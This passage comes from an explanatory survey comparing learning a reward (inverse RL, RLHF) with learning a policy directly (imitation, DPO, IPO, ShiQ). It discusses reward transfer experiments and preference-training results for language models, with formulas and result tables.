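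A later paper, *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data* (2016), improved RCAL's optimisation. RCAL's criterion is not convex, but it equals one convex function minus another. The new procedure replaces the subtracted function with a linear approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. No round makes the criterion worse, although the search can still end at a local optimum. On Garnets with deterministic transitions, the new procedure gave better results than the original gradient descent.

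### The 2017 experiments and the limits of Garnets

In their 2017 journal paper, Piot and colleagues compared IRL algorithms built on set-policies with the more common trajectory-matching algorithms, which look for a reward that makes the apprentice's trajectories resemble the expert's. According to the abstract, the set-policy algorithms outperformed both standard IRL and standard imitation methods and gave more robust solutions. This is consistent with the formal equivalence because the algorithms work from limited data.

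All the experts in the 2013 and 2014 simulations were optimal for a reward that fits the MDP exactly. People make mistakes, change their minds and respond to things that the recorded state leaves out. An IRL method may interpret a mistake as a preference, while a classifier may copy it, and experiments with perfect experts can't show which is worse. Neighbouring states in the plain Garnets also have nothing in common, so the results are weak evidence about how learners perform when they generalise from images or other rich inputs. The practical value of the informativeness hypothesis depends on how often real tasks have sparse or state-only rewards, which the simulations didn't measure.

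### Do learned rewards transfer?

The ambiguity in the two-state example grows when a reward can also depend on where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to place X or place Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 on arrival at either place has the same average as a reward of 2 at X and 0 at Y, so an expert who cares about the average behaves identically under both. If the probability of X rises to 90%, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages 1.8. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about the expert, this ambiguity means a learned reward cannot be guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under different dynamics. This problem did not arise in the perturbed Garnets, because their rewards depended only on the state and the action.

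Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards on state-action pairs and an expert who randomises a little. They show that demonstrations from one environment are enough for approximate transfer if the new dynamics are sufficiently close to the old ones. For arbitrary new dynamics, the apprentice needs experts in at least two environments that differ enough.

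A small difference between the training environments may not be enough to identify the true reward. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the expert wants to be in state 1. Actions have no effect in the first training environment and almost none in the second, so the exact opposite of the true reward fits the expert's behavior in both nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, an apprentice with this reward tends to leave.

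Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer using only recorded data. They used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, and changed the transition probabilities while keeping the same reachable states, much as in the 2013 perturbations. The apprentice had 2,500 expert episodes from the original environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one. Estimating the reward and the new Q-function together, instead of in sequence, cut the mean squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The experiment did not include a copier for comparison. It also used a convention, fixed in advance, that selects one reward, so it concerns estimation errors more than ambiguity about the reward.

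In 2013, Piot and colleagues proposed learning a reward from several perturbed versions of the same MDP. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and included copiers in the test. Their random MDPs had 20 states and 5 actions, with a separate random reward for each state-action pair. The apprentice received 100 expert trajectories of 100 steps, either all from one environment or spread over a set of ten. Its score was its worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments. In one type of training set, the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while the other type mixed similar environments with very different ones.

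| Method | Evenly varied set: loss × 100 | Unevenly varied set: loss × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from one environment, copying transferred better than IRL. This agrees with the 2013 result for the same general kind of reward. IRL did best when it could choose which environments to watch the expert in. On the uneven set, IRL with a simple rotation barely beat a copier trained in one environment, so the choice of environments mattered more than the reward.

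The copier for several environments used RIME, a method that learns one policy meant to work in all of them. On the even set, it removed most of the loss without estimating any reward, so much of the improvement there came from the variety of the demonstrations. As in 2013, the IRL methods planned with the exact dynamics of each new environment. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems, where such planning is impossible, to future work.

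## The same choice in training language models on human preferences

A language model is also a policy. The state is a prompt x, the action is an answer y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. To improve an existing model, π_ref, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They can fit a reward function to these comparisons and then train the policy to maximise it, or train the policy directly on the comparisons.

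### RLHF and DPO

The route through a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting r is a classification problem. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, and training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then looks for the policy that maximises

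E[ r(x,y) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins with the exact solution of that maximisation:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains, rearranging this formula expresses the reward through the policy:

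r(x,y) = β·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Minimising it trains the policy by classification, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

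Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives each half the time. The reward gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With β = 1, both routes produce a model that gives A 80% of the time. With β = 2 the share is 67%, and with β = 0.5 it is 94%.

### From J* to DPO through IQ-Learn

Like J*, the inverse optimal Bellman operator, DPO derives a reward from something a classifier has learned. J* starts from a table of scores and assumes the agent always takes the top-scoring action, whereas DPO starts from probabilities.

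An imitation method called IQ-Learn lies between them. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, assume an expert who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). The reward is then

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[ log Σ exp Q(s′,a′) ],

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. This is J* with the maximum replaced by a softened version. For scores of 9 and 8.1, the maximum is 9 and the softened value is 9.34. The correspondence between scores and rewards is again one-to-one, so IQ-Learn trains a single Q-function and obtains both the policy and the reward from it. With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while generative adversarial imitation learning scored 233.

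Matthieu Geist co-authored IQ-Learn, which cites the 2017 journal paper for an inverse Bellman operator "similar to our own" but doesn't cite the 2013 comparison. Garg and colleagues also describe RCAL, the regularised classifier of 2014, as a special case of their framework. They warn that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, which limits their use when the environment changes.

To get from this formula to DPO, treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. Let V(s) be the softened value of state s, now measured relative to π_ref, and set γ = 1. The reward for one token is then

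r(s,a) = β·log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s) − V(s′).

Adding this up over a whole answer cancels every V except the one for the prompt, which equals β·log Z(x). The total is DPO's formula for the reward. If the whole answer counts as one action, however, there is no next state, so an action's score is its reward and J* changes nothing. DPO's formula then comes entirely from the softened choice.

### Where the likeness ends

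Demonstrations show only what the expert did. Comparisons also include rejected answers, so they supply some of the evidence about bad actions that expert recordings lacked in the 2013 and 2014 experiments. Repeated comparisons measure how strong a preference is, since an 80% majority implies a larger reward gap than a 60% majority. An optimal driver's demonstrations don't reveal the size of that gap, because the driver moves left whether the left lane is slightly better or much better.

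The dynamics matter less too. Even when each token is treated as a separate action, the next state is the old text with that token added, and this rule never changes. So there is no direct counterpart to the 2013 experiments with perturbed dynamics, where a reward helped because the apprentice could plan again. A model that uses software tools or holds a long conversation is different, because its next state also depends on the tool's output or the other speaker's reply.

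The KL penalty removes much of the ambiguity. Under J*, the button reward and the place reward led to the same policy. With the penalty, each reward has a single optimal policy, and that policy determines the reward up to one constant per prompt. The comparisons still don't constrain answers that nobody compared.

### Piot's later position: IPO

Piot returned to this choice at Google DeepMind in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023), written with six co-authors. The paper identifies two approximations in RLHF. The first is that a single number per answer can stand in for comparisons between answers, which fails, for example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The second is that a reward model can correctly score the new kinds of answer that the policy produces during training. DPO avoids the second approximation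 but still assumes one number per answer.

That assumption causes problems when preferences are nearly certain. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and the best policy never produces B, however large β is. Small samples often make preferences look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent raters will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512), and DPO will then treat the preference as certain.

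RLHF starts from the same assumption, but Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because the reward model, which developers also regularise, never fits the infinite gap. The fitted reward is too small, which keeps the policy near the starting model. In 2013, Piot and colleagues had treated errors in an estimated reward purely as harmful, but here an imperfect fit is useful.

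The remedy in the 2023 paper is still a direct method. It describes not training a reward function as "a clear advantage" of DPO and puts the brake into the loss instead. The new method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), minimises

( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )².

The target for the gap is now finite. If everyone prefers A and the starting model is equally likely to produce A or B, a model trained with IPO produces A 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.1. DPO pushes this figure towards 100% for both values of β.

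The experiments used three or four possible answers and no language model. With three answers and one comparison per pair, DPO converged on the answer that won both its comparisons at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when β was large. The researchers didn't run RLHF, so they didn't test their explanation of what restrains it. The paper cites neither the 2013 nor the 2017 work.

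### Separating the reward model from fresh samples

Unlike DPO, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, standard RLHF has a separate reward model and trains on fresh answers sampled from the current policy. A method can have either of these features without the other. In online DPO, people or another AI can compare fresh answers directly, without a separate reward model, and some other methods optimise a reward using only old answers.

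The 2024 comparisons mostly favoured RLHF or fresh samples, but they often changed several things at once. Shusheng Xu and colleagues compared DPO on fixed data with PPO on fresh samples in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Yunhao Tang and colleagues concluded that feedback on the policy's own answers adds something a fixed data set lacks. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* reported that methods did better if they used fresh samples and actively lowered the probability of some answers.

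Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a tighter comparison. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise forum posts. Every run began from the same supervised model and used the same human comparisons and the same DPO loss. For the online runs, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and used the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as a new training pair. GPT-4o then judged the results against summaries written by people:

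| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on fixed data | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on fixed data, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online runs used no extra human data. The reward model was trained only on the original comparisons, so its labels could not add information about what people wanted. The gain must come from how training used the information already in those comparisons.

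These runs still add the reward model and the fresh samples together. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also tests the reward model on its own, by measuring how well different reward functions predict human choices in held-out comparisons, with no further training of the policy. For the smaller model, the separate reward model had a validation likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for the reward implied by DPO. Removing the starting model from DPO's formula raised its figure to 0.567, so the reference term accounts for part of the difference. The separate reward model was also better at picking the best of up to 25 summaries when all the reward functions scored the same samples from the same policy.

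The source of the samples mattered in another experiment, in which the researchers built a new data set from the supervised model's own summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Plain DPO reached 56.8%. Training a reward model and using it to label samples from the same supervised model reached only 58.8%, but labelling samples from the improved DPO model reached 65.2%. That last run included extra training, but this probably explains little of the gain, because a second pass of DPO had added only 2.5 points in the earlier experiment. A good reward model seems to help most when it labels the improved policy's own answers.

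More samples alone did little. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online runs raised the win rate by half a point or less.

### Is a reward simpler to learn than a policy?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same solutions under ideal conditions, including exact optimisation and equally expressive rewards and policies. As with J*, the exact correspondence does not show which object is easier to learn from limited data. Swamy and colleagues propose that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, then considers only policies that are optimal for such rewards, while DPO has to search among all policies.

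They tested this explanation on tasks where it predicts that online training has no advantage. When summaries could have only two words, online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to just 23.2%. In another test, the reward was the overlap with a hidden reference summary, so judging an answer required knowing almost exactly what to write. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. Both results fit the prediction, although other explanations remain possible. The models were small, the normal summaries had at most 53 tokens, and GPT-4o supplied most of the judgements.

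The 2013 simulations fit this idea, since IRL did worst with dense random rewards, which are as complicated as a Q-function. But Piot and colleagues stressed how far the immediate reward reveals the right action, which is a different property from simplicity. A reward for pressing the left button in every state is simple, but it also reveals the right action, so copying would work just as well. Another difference is that RLHF and DPO use the same information about how text grows, whereas in 2013 only the IRL methods used the dynamics.

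*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise reason why DPO may need more data. DPO's policy has to represent a token-level Q-function, which combines the reward with what the starting model is likely to write next. This Q-function can be dense even when the reward is sparse. In the two-state example, the place reward took only two values, but its four scores were all different.

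They construct a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect an unknown part of the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's squared error shrinks like d/n, while that of a reward estimator that exploits the sparsity shrinks like (k·log d)/n. If d = 1,000 and k = 50, the second error is about a third of the first, ignoring constants. However, the lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least of order d². For n that large, the guarantee for their computationally efficient estimator, √((k·log d)/n), is weaker than DPO's rate. The advantage is therefore proved only for an estimator that limits the number of features exactly, which is much harder to compute.

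The result also depends on what each model can represent. With unlimited data, Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimal behaviour. Fresh samples don't always close this gap. If instead the policy is flexible enough and the reward model is not, DPO does at least as well. Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model were consistent with this. RLHF did better when they gave it the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted. In another test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the advantage of learning a reward separately appeared as the number of comparisons fell.

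### ShiQ: a reward without fresh samples

Geist and Pietquin worked on a method that uses a reward but doesn't need fresh samples. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, treat the scores that a language model assigns to possible next tokens as shifted Q-values. For an answer with total reward R, the optimal policy satisfies, at every position t,

R(x,y) = β·log( π(rest of y | text so far)/π_ref(rest of y | text so far) ) + V(text before t).

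ShiQ minimises the squared difference between the two sides of this relation, summed over all positions. DPO uses the relation only at the start of the answer, where V cancels between the two answers. ShiQ computes V from the token scores of the new and old models, so it can learn from single answers and from rewards given partway through an answer.

The difference was clearest on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the end. DPO and another method, which both learned from whole trajectories, missed the intermediate reward, while ShiQ found both rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ShiQ also outperformed a multi-turn version of DPO on a benchmark of multi-step software calls. These tests show the benefit of detailed rewards, not of estimating rewards from comparisons. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model, which they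 say is rare in practice.

One of their smaller tests supports the 2023 argument about overfitting. They trained DPO on comparisons among three options in which the option with the higher reward always won, and DPO converged to a biased policy. ShiQ, which they trained on the rewards themselves, converged to the correct policy.

The paper cites a different 2017 paper by Geist, Piot and Pietquin, on the kind of squared Bellman error that ShiQ minimises. It doesn't cite the 2013 comparison or the journal paper that introduced J*, and neither does *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

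### Results from 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the evidence as mixed: DPO is simpler and often strong, but carefully tuned RLHF with fresh samples can do better on harder preference problems. Newer measurements show how much the starting model matters. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared DPO, direct optimisation of a reward and PARED, an IRL method, on a standard set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each method began either from a released instruction-following model or from a version with further supervised training. The table shows how often the result beat the released model, leaving out ties:

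| Method and starting model | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO, from released model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward, from released model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED, from released model | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| DPO, from supervised model | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward, from supervised model | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| PARED, from supervised model | 85.8% | 61.8% |

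When training started from the released models, DPO brought no improvement, and both methods that use a reward did better. After supervised training, the order depended on the model. DPO did better than direct reward optimisation on Qwen, where direct reward optimisation scored below supervised training alone, but clearly worse on Gemma. Small differences between rows are weak evidence about which method is better, because the methods were never compared directly with each other and many comparisons were ties (344 of 800 for DPO from the released Qwen model).
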